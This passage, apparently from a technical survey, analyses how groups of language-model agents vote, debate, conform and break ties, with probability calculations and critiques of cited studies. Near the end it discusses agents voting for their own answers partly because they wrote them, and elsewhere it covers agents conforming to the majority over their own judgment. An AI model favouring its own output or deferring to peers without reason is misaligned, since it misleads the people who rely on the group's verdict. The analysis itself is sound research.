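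Yang's group also tested AgentAuditor with three agents on two sets of factual questions. On MuSiQue, where each answer depends on several linked facts, accuracy was 29.8% with majority voting, 30.5% with the ordinary judge, and 34.2% with AgentAuditor. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59.9%, 58.5%, and 63.4%. Without its special training, the auditor scored 32.3% on MuSiQue and 60.9% on TriviaQA, so the tree accounts for about half of its advantage over the judge and the training for the rest.

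On MuSiQue, the auditor overruled the vote on half of the questions on which the agents disagreed, and only 26% of these changes produced a right answer. The paper's figures imply that for every 100 such questions, about 13 changes corrected an error, six replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

In 83% of the majority's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA, no agent had given the right answer, so no method of selecting among the agents' answers could have avoided these errors. The agents would have had to produce better answers, which is one purpose of discussion.

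### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

In a multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers and reasoning, revise their own, and usually vote at the end. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that the vote provides most of the benefit. In their mathematical model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

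Suppose five identical agents each give the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong one a weight of 4, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of their five first answers will be right. If each agent adds three right answers and two wrong ones to its weights, they become 9 and 6, and its chance stays at 60%. If four answers are right, the chance rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. These changes cancel out on average, however many rounds the agents debate. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

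The result concerns each agent's chance of being right, and discussion can still make the group's vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a vote on the first answers would be right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% after one round of discussion. By then all five agents have read the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

The theorem assumes that agents respond to how many others gave an answer, not to their reasons. It also assumes that each agent reads answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, which holds if all are copies of one model and read everyone's answers. People who expect debate to help believe that a good argument persuades more often than a bad one. The first assumption rules this out, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

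Choi and colleagues ran five copies of one model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. The Qwen result depends heavily on simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The Llama result is more consistent, with voting ahead on six of the seven benchmarks.

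The theory also fits arithmetic poorly. After five rounds of debate, the Qwen group scored 67%, while one agent working alone averaged 81%. Discussion apparently lowered the score, though the theory predicts that it will neither help nor hurt.

The researchers then changed the debate to favour right answers. When agents kept any right answer they had given, average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, but this requires knowing which answers are right. More practical versions, which encouraged agents to keep or adopt the majority's answer, beat ordinary debate but did not reach the 76.9% for voting without debate. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates were within half a percentage point of each other on both benchmarks tested.

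### What might make discussion help

Other theorists reach a different conclusion by changing the assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi's theorem with another 2025 result, in which Hu and colleagues give conditions under which debate beats majority voting. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to Choi's model. In this model, agents become more accurate on average from round to round if training makes their critiques favour the correct answer.

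In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the debates in two ways. They generated ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. They also trained agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the others' confidence. They proved that expected accuracy rises if more confident answers are more often right.

Starting with varied answers raised the chance that one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. But it also discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten original answers are A and the others are B, C and D, the selected five contain at most two As. A loses its clear lead and has to regain it in the debate.

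With both changes, Qwen scored 36.1% on GPQA, compared with 33.5% for a majority vote, and 76.9% on MMLU, compared with 76.4%. The majority vote used five answers from the untrained model, so some of the improvement may come from the training or the extra answers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break down the difference between the accuracy of a debate and that of a vote on the first answers:

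Gain = right minority answers recovered + right answers newly found − right majority answers lost

Debate can get more of the harder questions right and still not improve overall accuracy if it overturns even a small share of the majority's right answers. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the first vote is right on 70, only a minority of agents is right on 15, and no agent is right on the other 15. If debate recovers six of the minority's right answers, finds one that no agent had, and overturns four that the vote had right, accuracy rises by three points. If it overturns seven instead of four, accuracy does not change.

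In one study, debate improved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B but not that of the older Qwen2.5-3B. Debates among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers, which used a similar amount of computation. However, 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. For OLMo 3 7B, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%, with each method ahead on four sets.

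The researchers also tested whether a final judge could replace discussion. Across several groups and benchmarks, the first vote was right on 76.1% of questions. Applying their combination of voting and judging to the first answers raised this to 76.5%. Applying it after three rounds of discussion gave 78.5%, so discussion added about two points that judging the first answers did not.

Another of their tests examined whether agents respond to the quality of an argument. The researchers gave agents arguments for right and wrong answers, equal in length and with the stated answers removed. Agents favoured the right answer more after reading an argument for it than after reading an argument for a wrong one. But an agent that believed every argument would show the same difference, because each argument still points towards its conclusion. The test would show that truth has an advantage only if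 arguments for right answers moved agents further than arguments for wrong ones.

The gains from discussion in these newer studies are evidence that Choi's result does not hold in general, though they are small and come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 might recognise sound arguments better, but their first votes would also leave fewer errors to correct.

### Voting or continuing until agents agree

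A group can end a discussion by voting or continue until enough agents agree. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared seven such rules using three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model from 2024. Four were voting rules, which used single-choice, ranked, cumulative and approval ballots. The agents discussed the question for three rounds before voting, and held another round if the vote tied.

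The other three rules required consensus. Agents spoke in turn and stated whether they agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agreed. With three agents, two in agreement (66.7%) meet both of the first two thresholds, so any difference between the results of those two rules must be due to chance.

The table shows the average scores for each family of rules, excluding approval ballots, and for one agent reasoning step by step. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test scored by how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

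| | One agent, 8B | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | One agent, 70B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

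With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tests and 13.2 points lower on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend choosing between the two methods according to the type of task, but nearly all of voting's advantage came from two of the reasoning tests, SQuAD and MuSR. On the third, StrategyQA, its advantage was 0.2 points.

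The MuSR result does not hold for the larger model, which did slightly better with consensus than with voting. According to the paper's appendix, the small model had failed to follow the MuSR instructions under the consensus rules and when working alone. The SQuAD gap remained at 13.5 points, but voting did better only when the passage contained an answer. With the small model, consensus did better on questions the passage did not answer, perhaps because each agent could object to an unsupported answer.

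Consensus's advantage on knowledge questions also shrank with the larger model, to 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on GPQA, and voting led by 1.1 points on MMLU. A single agent beat both the voting and consensus averages on all three knowledge tests and on MuSR. These results only weakly support a general rule that reasoning tasks need voting and knowledge tasks need consensus.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of discussion length, because voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the agents discussed for more rounds before voting, but rose again at ten rounds. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

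Approval ballots often produced no decision. On MMLU, the small model's agents had not settled on an answer after five rounds in 59% of cases, because they tended to approve every answer. When this happened, the system used the first agent's solution. Single-choice ballots produced a winner on the first vote 99% of the time.

Requiring everyone to agree did not clearly help either. On MMLU, the small model scored 54.2% with unanimity, against 53.2% and 54.6% with the two lower thresholds, which were identical to each other. Unanimity is strong evidence when voters are independent, but agents that speak in turn can agree because they have read the first answer. In this experiment, 59.5% of unanimous decisions came in the first round, so in many of them the agents may have accepted the first speaker's solution.

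### Conformity and ways to limit it

Agents conform when they adopt the group's answer because others hold it. The herding described earlier arose from visible vote counts, but discussion has a similar effect even without a published count, because agents can see what the others think.

In one group of four Qwen3-4B agents in *When Debate Helps*, five rounds of discussion raised the accuracy of the vote from 72.3% to 76.3%. But the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. By the end, no right answers remained in the minority, so an auditor brought in at that point would have had none to recover.

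In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the errors in 3,211 failed discussions. Errors involving agreement became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. The models marked premature consensus in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of a sample of successful ones.

That contrast probably overstates the role of conformity. The researchers hid the outcome when successful discussions were labelled, but built their labels for failed discussions from summaries of the failure. A reader who knows that a group was wrong is more likely to call its agreement premature.

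When Pitre and colleagues increased groups from three agents to seven, failures did not become significantly less common, and groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Giving agents a search tool had a much larger effect, reducing failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require connecting facts. Much of that improvement may reflect better information, but outside evidence also gives an agent something to rely on besides the others' opinions.

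A simpler remedy is to have every agent write its own draft first. In the experiments by Kaesberg's group, agents usually built on the first speaker's solution, and independent drafts raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, which also stopped agents from conversing and showed them only the solutions from the previous round, raised accuracy by 7.4 points under the voting rules. Telling agents to be more critical made no reliable difference.

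When agents could exchange only their reasoning and not their answers, their final answers still became more alike, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. In another test, an agent saw the group's final answer and could object to it. On StrategyQA, agents objected 60% less often when they could also read the discussion. Some may have had good reason to find the arguments convincing, but the replacement answers from agents that did object were no better on average.

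The information agents receive when they vote seems to matter less. Kaesberg found in the earlier thesis that changing it had minimal impact on results. By then the agents had already discussed the question. A designer who wants independent judgments has to collect them before the discussion starts. The designer can also keep those first answers as candidates in the final vote, even if every agent has since abandoned them.

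## What counts as a tie and how ties are broken

A vote among agents can fail to produce a winner, whether or not they have discussed the question first. Tian's group recorded ties on 14.1% of questions with neutral labels and 23.2% with model names showing. In Kaesberg's experiments, agents that used approval ballots often had no winner after five rounds. A system that must return an answer therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, and in a small group that rule can determine the output for a large share of the questions.

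### Four situations that go by the same name

The simplest tie is an equal count at the top, such as 2-2 or 1-1-1-1. A 2-1-1 split has a leader, so it counts as a tie only if the system requires a majority. In a majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no answer leads overall. The three margins can differ, though, so the system may still be able to pick a winner, for example by ignoring the narrowest result.

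A judge that compares two answers may return the verdict "tie". *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of vote from a tie in the vote count. Suppose one judge picks A and three say "tie". If "tie" counts as its own category, it wins 3-1 and the group has no preference. If the designer ignores "tie" verdicts, A wins 1-0. If each "tie" gives half a vote to each answer, A wins 2.5-1.5.

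Some ties are harmless because the tied texts give the same final answer. The rest of this section assumes that the designer has merged texts with the same final answer before counting the votes.

### Why an odd number of voters is not enough

An odd number of voters cannot split equally between two options, but with three or more options the top answers can still tie, as when nine voters split 4-4-1 or 3-3-3. When three independent voters choose among four answers, with each voter right 70% of the time and errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, all three will choose different answers on about 13% of questions.

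Ties of this kind occur in practice. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used three models as judges to label responses to safety and knowledge tests. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 items, and pairwise agreement was 53.5%, 36.2% and 49.0%. Unanimous items count towards all three pairwise rates and items with exactly two matching labels count towards only one, which implies that exactly two judges agreed on 71.5% of items. The remaining items, about 6% or nearly 17,000, received three different labels.

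A group with an odd number of agents can also end up with an even number of votes if one is dropped. In *Tree of Agents*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had five agents read different parts of a novel, share what they found and vote on the answer to a question about the plot. An agent that finds too little information answers "none", and the system drops its vote. If one of the five answers "none", the other four can split 2-2.

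With two options and four independent voters of accuracy p, the probability of a 2-2 tie is 6p²(1 − p)², where 6 is the number of ways to choose which two voters are right. The probability is 37.5% for voters who guess, 26.5% for voters who are right 70% of the time, and 4.9% at 90%. Ties become rarer slowly as the group grows, with ten voters of 70% accuracy tying on 10.3% of questions and twenty on 3.1%.

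### What a coin toss does to the fourth vote

When a coin toss breaks ties, four independent voters who are each right 70% of the time do no better than three, whose majority is right 78.4% of the time. The same holds whatever accuracy the voters share.

The fourth vote matters only if the first three split 2-1 and the fourth voter joins the minority, since any other result keeps its winner. There are two ways for this to happen:

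- The first three favour the right answer 2-1 and the fourth voter is wrong. The probability is 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p) = 3p²(1 − p)².
- The first three favour the wrong answer 2-1 and the fourth voter is right. The probability is 3p(1 − p)² × p = 3p²(1 − p)².

When a fourth voter joins three, a wrong vote can tie a 2–1 majority for the right answer, or a right vote can tie a 2–1 majority for the wrong one. These cases are equally likely, and each occurs on 13.2% of questions if every voter is independently right 70% of the time. A coin flip reverses the original result in half of these ties, so on average the fourth vote loses as many right results as it gains, and accuracy stays at 78.4%. A direct count gives the same total. At least three of the four voters are right with probability 0.652, and adding half of the 0.265 probability of a tie gives 0.784. The same argument works for going from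 any odd number of voters to the next even number.

### Why every tie-breaking rule gives something up

When two agents vote on two answers, no rule can treat both voters alike, treat both answers alike, avoid chance and always produce a single winner.

A deterministic rule that treats voters alike and answers alike cannot pick a winner from a 1-1 tie. Suppose agent 1 votes for A, agent 2 votes for B, and the rule elects A. If the agents exchange votes, each answer still has one vote, so a rule that treats voters alike must elect A again. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names of the two answers, so a rule that treats answers alike must elect B instead. The same argument applies if the rule elects B at the start, and to four agents that split 2-2.

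Each tie-breaking rule therefore drops one of the four requirements. A fixed order of candidates favours some answers. A designated judge has more say than the other voters, and a random choice makes the result depend on chance. Abstention leaves the question without a winner. The remaining options are to collect more votes or to use information that the ballots don't contain, such as how confident each model is.

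If independent voters are equally accurate and split evenly between two equally plausible answers, each answer is right with probability one half. Any tie-breaking rule that uses only the vote count will therefore be right half the time on average.

### Fixed orders, random draws and designated judges

Breaking ties by a fixed order of agents is easy and always gives the same output for the same ballots, but every tie between the same agents goes the same way. If the agent at the top of the list is weaker than the others, the group adopts its mistakes in ties involving that agent. The top agent also has an incentive to create ties, a form of manipulation discussed in a later section.

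*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) took several samples from one model and broke ties in favour of the answer that appeared first. Because the samples are independent draws, each tied answer is equally likely to have come first, so the rule chooses among them at random without needing a random number. If the rule were applied to a fixed list of different agents, it would always favour those near the top.

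A random draw treats the tied answers equally, but running the system twice on the same ballots can give two different outputs. Designers can avoid this by using a seed, a starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. They need to set the seed before the vote, because otherwise someone could try several and keep the one that gives the preferred result.

A designated judge makes sense if one agent is known to be better than the rest. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and three are right 70% of the time, and they split 2-2 on a question with two options. The stronger agent's side is right 63% of the time. Following that agent in every tie gives the group an overall accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 81.6% for a coin toss. The log-odds weights described earlier lead to the same decisions for this group, because the stronger agent's extra weight is enough to break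 a tie but not to overturn a 3-1 vote.

Han and Takahashi's panel uses a rule of this sort, which ranks the judges by size (27, 8 and 4 billion parameters). Size is only a rough guide to accuracy, but it is a better basis for ranking judges than their order in a configuration file.

### A runoff among tutoring agents

A runoff repeats the vote with only the tied answers. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) used a runoff in a peer vote among four agents that tutored simulated students in science and programming. One agent broke problems into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one encouraged the student, and one prompted the student to reflect. Each agent proposed a reply, read anonymous criticism, revised its proposal, and voted without seeing which agent had written each proposal.

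If the vote tied, the agents criticised the tied proposals again and held one more vote. If the second vote also tied, the winner was the proposal that ranked highest in a fixed order: steps, then misconceptions, encouragement and reflection. The researchers based this order on a common ranking of priorities in older tutoring systems and acknowledge that a different order would have changed the results.

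| Ballot | Tutoring turns | Share settled by the fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 222 | 10% |
| Ranked (3, 2, 1 and 0 points) | 223 | 5% |
| Cumulative (25 points per agent) | 236 | 3% |
| Approval | 234 | 14% |

Ballots with more possible totals tied less often, but fewer ties do not mean clearer support for the winner. When four agents have 25 points each, a proposal can win by one point out of 100. That lead counts as the group's choice, whereas the fixed order would have decided a tie.

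When the four agents cast single-choice ballots, the runoff could break a tie only if one of them changed its vote. Four votes can tie for first place only as 2-2 or 1-1-1-1, so every agent already supports one of the tied proposals and eliminating the others frees no votes. With five agents, a 2-2-1 split would leave one to choose between the two leaders. The agents in this study did seem open to persuasion. In 56 to 70% of turns, depending on the ballot, the proposal that led before the criticism and revision lost the final vote, although the proposals had also changed by then.

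The fixed order also complicates the count of which agent won most often. The only agent with 70 wins under approval voting was the one that prompted reflection. It was last in the order, so it could never win a tie, and all of its wins came from votes. This contradicts Qiu and Gill's warning that some of an agent's 70 wins would come from the fallback. The fallback could only have helped the other three agents, and the agent at the top of the order won every unresolved tie it was part of.

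### Adding voters until one answer leads

Adding a fifth voter to break a tie improves accuracy more than adding the fourth voter did in the earlier proof. If four independent voters with 70% accuracy split 2-2, a fifth will pick the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Calling the fifth voter only when there is a tie raises the group's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%. Using five voters on every question gives the same accuracy, because a fifth vote can't overturn a 3-1 or 4-0 majority, but calling the fifth only for ties takes an average of just 4.26 votes per question. Yu and colleagues break ties this way, by asking one more independent agent. The method can fail if the new agent chooses a third answer.

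Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, consider breaking ties at random only slightly worse than asking more agents. This is a fair judgment for the groups of 10 to 50 they discuss. With ten voters who are each 70% accurate, asking an eleventh to break ties would add about two percentage points of accuracy over a random choice, compared with more than five in the group of four.

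A designer can go further and keep sampling votes until one answer leads by k. MAKER, a 2025 multi-agent system, uses this rule. With two options and independent votes of accuracy p, the probability of ending on the right answer is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The formula follows from pairing up sequences of votes. Suppose k is 3 and sampling stops after a particular sequence of five right votes and two wrong ones. That sequence has probability p⁵(1 − p)². Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that stops at the same point with the wrong answer ahead, and its probability is p²(1 − p)⁵. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, whatever its length, so it is also the ratio of the probability of a right outcome to that of a wrong one.

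The average number of votes is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), where P is the probability of a right outcome. If p is exactly one half, the average is k². The table gives P, with the average number of votes in brackets.

| Required lead | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 (1) | 0.700 (1) | 0.900 (1) |
| 2 | 0.692 (3.8) | 0.845 (3.4) | 0.988 (2.4) |
| 3 | 0.771 (8.1) | 0.927 (6.4) | 0.999 (3.7) |
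| 4 | 0.835 (13.4) | 0.967 (9.3) | 0.9998 (5.0) |

If each vote is correct 70% of the time, stopping at a lead of three is slightly more accurate than always taking eleven votes, which gives an accuracy of 0.922, and it needs only 6.4 votes on average. It uses fewer votes because on easy questions the first three agree. On a hard question, many votes can pass before any answer leads by three, so a real system needs a maximum number of votes and a rule for choosing an answer when it reaches that limit.

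The formula also depends on each vote being a new, independent judgment. A group of four agents can provide only four of these. Asking the same agents again will mostly return the same votes, so a lead built from repeated votes is weak evidence.

More votes also can't help when the most common answer is wrong. If each vote is right 40% of the time on a question with two options, requiring a lead of three votes lowers accuracy to 23%. In an example from Vaidya and colleagues, a question has four valid answers and one invalid one. If each valid answer gets 15% of the samples and the invalid one gets 40%, a single sample is valid 60% of the time, but a large enough vote will almost always choose the invalid answer.

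This pattern appeared in tests on questions about cause and effect, such as which variables a researcher should control for, where several sets can be correct. In 576 groups of eight samples that contained at least one valid answer, an invalid answer was the sole winner in 226. Tie-breaking rules don't apply in those cases because the count isn't tied. A program that checked each solution against the formal definition of a valid answer selected a valid answer in 68.6% of them.

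### Declining to answer

A system that can pass a question to a person, or leave it blank, may do better to treat a tie as no answer. If four independent voters are each 70% accurate and a coin toss breaks ties, the group is right on 78.4% of two-option questions and wrong on 21.6%. If the group abstains on ties instead, it is right on 65.2%, wrong on 8.4% and leaves 26.5% unanswered. Of the answers it gives, 88.6% are right. A coin toss gets half of the ties wrong, so abstaining is worthwhile if a missing answer is less than half as bad as a wrong one.

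Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues treat a tie like a vote in which no answer reaches a chosen threshold, and the group abstains in both cases. They call the share of given answers that are right "trust" and the share of questions answered "yield". In one test, groups of Llama 3 8B copies extracted facts from the reports of 500 heart surgery patients. A single model was right about the severity of a leaking mitral valve 70% of the time, while 93% of the answers given were right with the strictest thresholds. Yield fell as the threshold rose, and most of the questions that went unanswered as a result were not ties, so the result supports abstention in general more than it supports any particular treatment of ties.

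Counting ties as abstentions can also change an experiment's conclusion. Feng and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, to judge pairs of answers. For each vote, they used two differently worded prompts and showed the answers in both orders, giving four verdicts. They compared two temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's output. A temperature of 0 makes verdicts more consistent, so one might expect it to improve the vote.

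For Qwen, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed accuracy by −1.9 percentage points when ties counted as abstentions and by +8.0 points when a fair coin settled each 2-2 split, although the votes were the same in both calculations. The results differed because the share of 2-2 ties rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. A coin toss turns half of all ties into right answers, so it added half of that increase, or 9.84 points, to the change in accuracy. The intervals for both accuracy changes include zero, so this experiment alone can't establish that a lower temperature helps or hurts. The interval for the 9.84-point difference runs from 1.7 to 18.0 and excludes zero. When the researchers later pooled results for 240 items, they found a gain of 2.9 points with the coin toss. For Gemma, whose share of ties barely changed, the choice of rule made a difference of half a point.

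Position bias explains most of Qwen's ties. At a temperature of 0, in 905 of 929 ties, all four verdicts favoured whichever answer came first, so each answer got two votes. Feng and colleagues also work out how this bias can raise accuracy under one rule and lower it under the other. For example, a judge that picks the right answer 60% of the time on average would do so in either order if it had no position bias. With strong position bias, it would pick the right answer every time that answer came first, but only 20% of the time when it came second.

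| Result of four votes (%) | No position bias | Strong position bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2-2 ties | 34.6 | 64.0 |
| Right, if ties count as no answer | 47.5 | 36.0 |
| Right, if a coin settles ties | 64.8 | 68.0 |

An evaluation that reports accuracy without stating how it treats ties is therefore hard to interpret. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and ties separately lets readers apply the rule that suits their purpose. Lowering Qwen's temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 points and increased abstentions by 14.7 points. By those estimates, the change is an improvement if an abstention is less than 87% as bad as an error.

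### When the tie-breaking rule decides most questions

A study mainly about choosing voters found a much larger effect. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few well-chosen models could forecast events as well as a vote among 25. They had all 25 models solve 350 problems in areas such as mathematics, science and planning, and converted the reasoning into vectors. They then grouped models with similar reasoning into clusters and picked the most typical model from each. With three clusters, the representatives were Qwen-2.5-72B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

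The researchers tested the groups on two sets of 100 questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended. The three representatives scored 0.302 on FutureX-Past and 0.810 on Bench to the Future, compared with 0.296 and 0.800 for all 25 models. The difference on Bench to the Future is a single question. The result is better evidence that using three models saves money than that it improves accuracy, since three models cost about a fifth as much to run. The choice of representatives may not have mattered much, because groups with one randomly chosen model from each cluster did at least as well as the representatives about one time in six on both sets.

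Ties occur only on FutureX-Past, because on Bench to the Future the models give probabilities and the group takes the median, which is always a single number. Many FutureX-Past questions ask for a set or a ranked list, such as the top finishers in a contest. Identical lists are rare, so the group selects the list with the highest average similarity to the others. Chetlapalli and colleagues call it a tie when several lists have the same average. This definition is wider than equal numbers of votes and makes ties much more common.

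Similarity between two lists is the same in both directions, so with two models, any two different lists tie. With three models, a tie is still likely. For example, if two lists of three names share two names and the third list shares none with either, the first two have the same average similarity. The share of decisions with a tie rose from 22.3% for yes-or-no questions to 80.6% for the hardest ranked lists. The scoring increases the effect of these ties, because the two levels with ranked lists count for 70% of the total.

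With two clusters instead of three, ties decided 72 of the 100 questions, and the group's score varied by 0.209 depending on the tie-breaking rule. That range is more than two thirds of the best group's score. With three clusters, ties decided 28 or 32 questions, depending on how the researchers formed the clusters, and the score varied by 0.012 or 0.052 across tie-breaking rules. The larger range is almost nine times the three representatives' lead over all 25 models on the same questions.

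The researchers had broken ties by taking the alphabetically first answer. To see if another rule would do better, they compared many combinations of rules in six larger groups, where models voted within their clusters and then the clusters voted with one another. The baseline was the average score of a random choice, which they calculated exactly by averaging the scores of all the tied answers. The table shows some of the combinations.

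| Ties within a cluster | Ties between clusters | Average difference from random choice | Groups that beat random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on all tied answers, splitting the vote | Reverse alphabetical | +0.019 | 6 of 6 |
| Follow the cluster's most typical model | Reverse alphabetical | +0.015 | 5 of 6 |
| Reverse alphabetical | Favour larger clusters | +0.012 | 6 of 6 |
| Reverse alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | +0.010 | 4 of 6 |
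| Alphabetical | Alphabetical | −0.022 | 0 of 6 |

Some of these rules scored higher than a random choice, but many meaningless rules would too. The researchers generated 300 arbitrary rules that ordered the answers by a scrambled code. The middle 90% of these scored from 0.046 below a random choice to 0.040 above it, and the best scored 0.080 above it. An arbitrary rule beat a random choice in all six groups 10% of the time. This happened so often because the groups shared questions and many members. By that standard, no rule was better than luck, and alphabetical order was not clearly worse.

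Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that tie-breaking is not a promising way to improve such forecasts, but their experiment can't quite establish that. With 100 questions, chance alone moves a rule's score by about 0.026 in either direction, so the experiment would probably have missed a true improvement of 0.02. The results do show that a fixed rule can change a score by more than the differences a study is trying to measure. For evaluations, the researchers recommend reporting the average over all tied answers, so that the score doesn't depend on a single rule or random draw.

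### Breaking ties by likelihood

In *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) found a tie-breaking rule that did beat random choice. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. If each gives one answer, the only possible tie is 1-1-1. Weights based on stated confidence could also settle such ties, but models tend to state similar, high figures. The researchers instead measured how probable each model found the text of each answer:

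1. Each model reads each of the three answers and calculates the probability of every token, given the question and the text before it.
2. The system takes the logarithm of these probabilities and averages them over the answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
3. It averages the three models' results for each answer and selects the answer with the highest score.

A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to another model's. Averaging over all three models gives each answer the benefit of its author's score once, although a model that assigns very high probability to its own wording could still have an advantage. The calculation needs no new text, so it takes less compute than asking for more votes. It requires access to the probabilities each model assigns to text it didn't write, which many commercial services don't provide.

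The table shows accuracy in percent. The upper limit is the share of questions on which at least one answer was right. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the MMLU figures are averages over six subjects, mostly mathematics.

| Test | Random choice | Likelihood | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after three rounds of debate | 81.0 | 84.9 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K, three answers per model | 76.2 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
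| GSM8K, one answer per model | 47.9 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| ARC, one answer per model | 83.9 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| MMLU, one answer per model | 54.5 | 56.5 | 72.2 |
| MMLU, after debate | 55.6 | 58.0 | 75.9 |

The figures for GSM8K with one answer per model can't be right. The score equals the upper limit, which would mean that the rule never missed a right answer. Elsewhere the paper reports 71%, which is above the limit, for the same setting when the rule decides every question instead of only the ties. The text also reports a gain of about one point on GSM8K without debate, which fits the row with three answers per model, not the 22-point jump in the row with one. Some of the paper's MMLU averages don't match its subject scores either. The averages in the table come from the subject scores, and they reduce the gain without debate from the reported 3.4 points to 2.0.

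The remaining results still favour likelihood. On GSM8K after debate, breaking ties by likelihood added 3.9 points, while repeated runs of the random rule varied by only about 0.24. Three other measures of the models' certainty did almost as well, scoring 84.3 to 84.9%. The benefit was much smaller when each model gave three answers, since nine votes tie less often than three. In that setting, choosing good voters mattered more than the tie-breaking rule. Nine answers from Qwen alone scored 82.6%, compared with 77.2% for the mixed group with the better rule.

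These results don't contradict those of Chetlapalli and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of rule on different tasks. Alphabetical order and cluster size have little or nothing to do with whether an answer is right. A model's likelihood score depends on the answer itself, and it can favour a sound solution over a flawed one in school mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues expect a model to be most certain about problems like those in its training data, but no model had seen the outcomes of the events in the forecasting test. Likelihood might therefore do no better than chance on forecasting, though neither study tested this.

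When agents answer questions with checkable answers, a measure of certainty is worth testing against random choice as a tie-breaker, using past questions on which the agents tied. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the tie-breaker because most questions don't end in a tie. If the measure of certainty does no better than random choice, a random draw with a recorded seed is easier to defend than an order that happens to favour one agent.

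## Why agents vote for their own answers

In Tian's experiment, GPT-5 voted for its own answer on most questions, whether or not names were visible. A high self-vote rate has three possible explanations, each with a different remedy.

### Three explanations for a self-vote

An agent may vote for its own answer because that answer is the best one. To check this, a designer can compare how often the agent votes for its own answer with how often that answer is right or, for essays, how often outside judges prefer it.

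An agent may instead vote for its own answer because it repeats the judgment that produced it. If it leaves out detector saturation when it counts observable stars, it will probably leave it out again when it evaluates the other answers, so it will still rate its own count as correct. It would vote just as readily for another agent's answer with the same mistake, and measuring how often it does so tests this explanation.

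Finally, the agent may favour an answer because it wrote it. A designer can measure this favouritism by taking the rate at which the agent votes for its own wrong answers and subtracting the rate at which it votes for other agents' equally wrong answers. Repeated judgment can also lead an agent to overrate its own answers, but that effect does not depend on who wrote them.

Suppose two agents each compare their own answer with a rival's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two answers is right.

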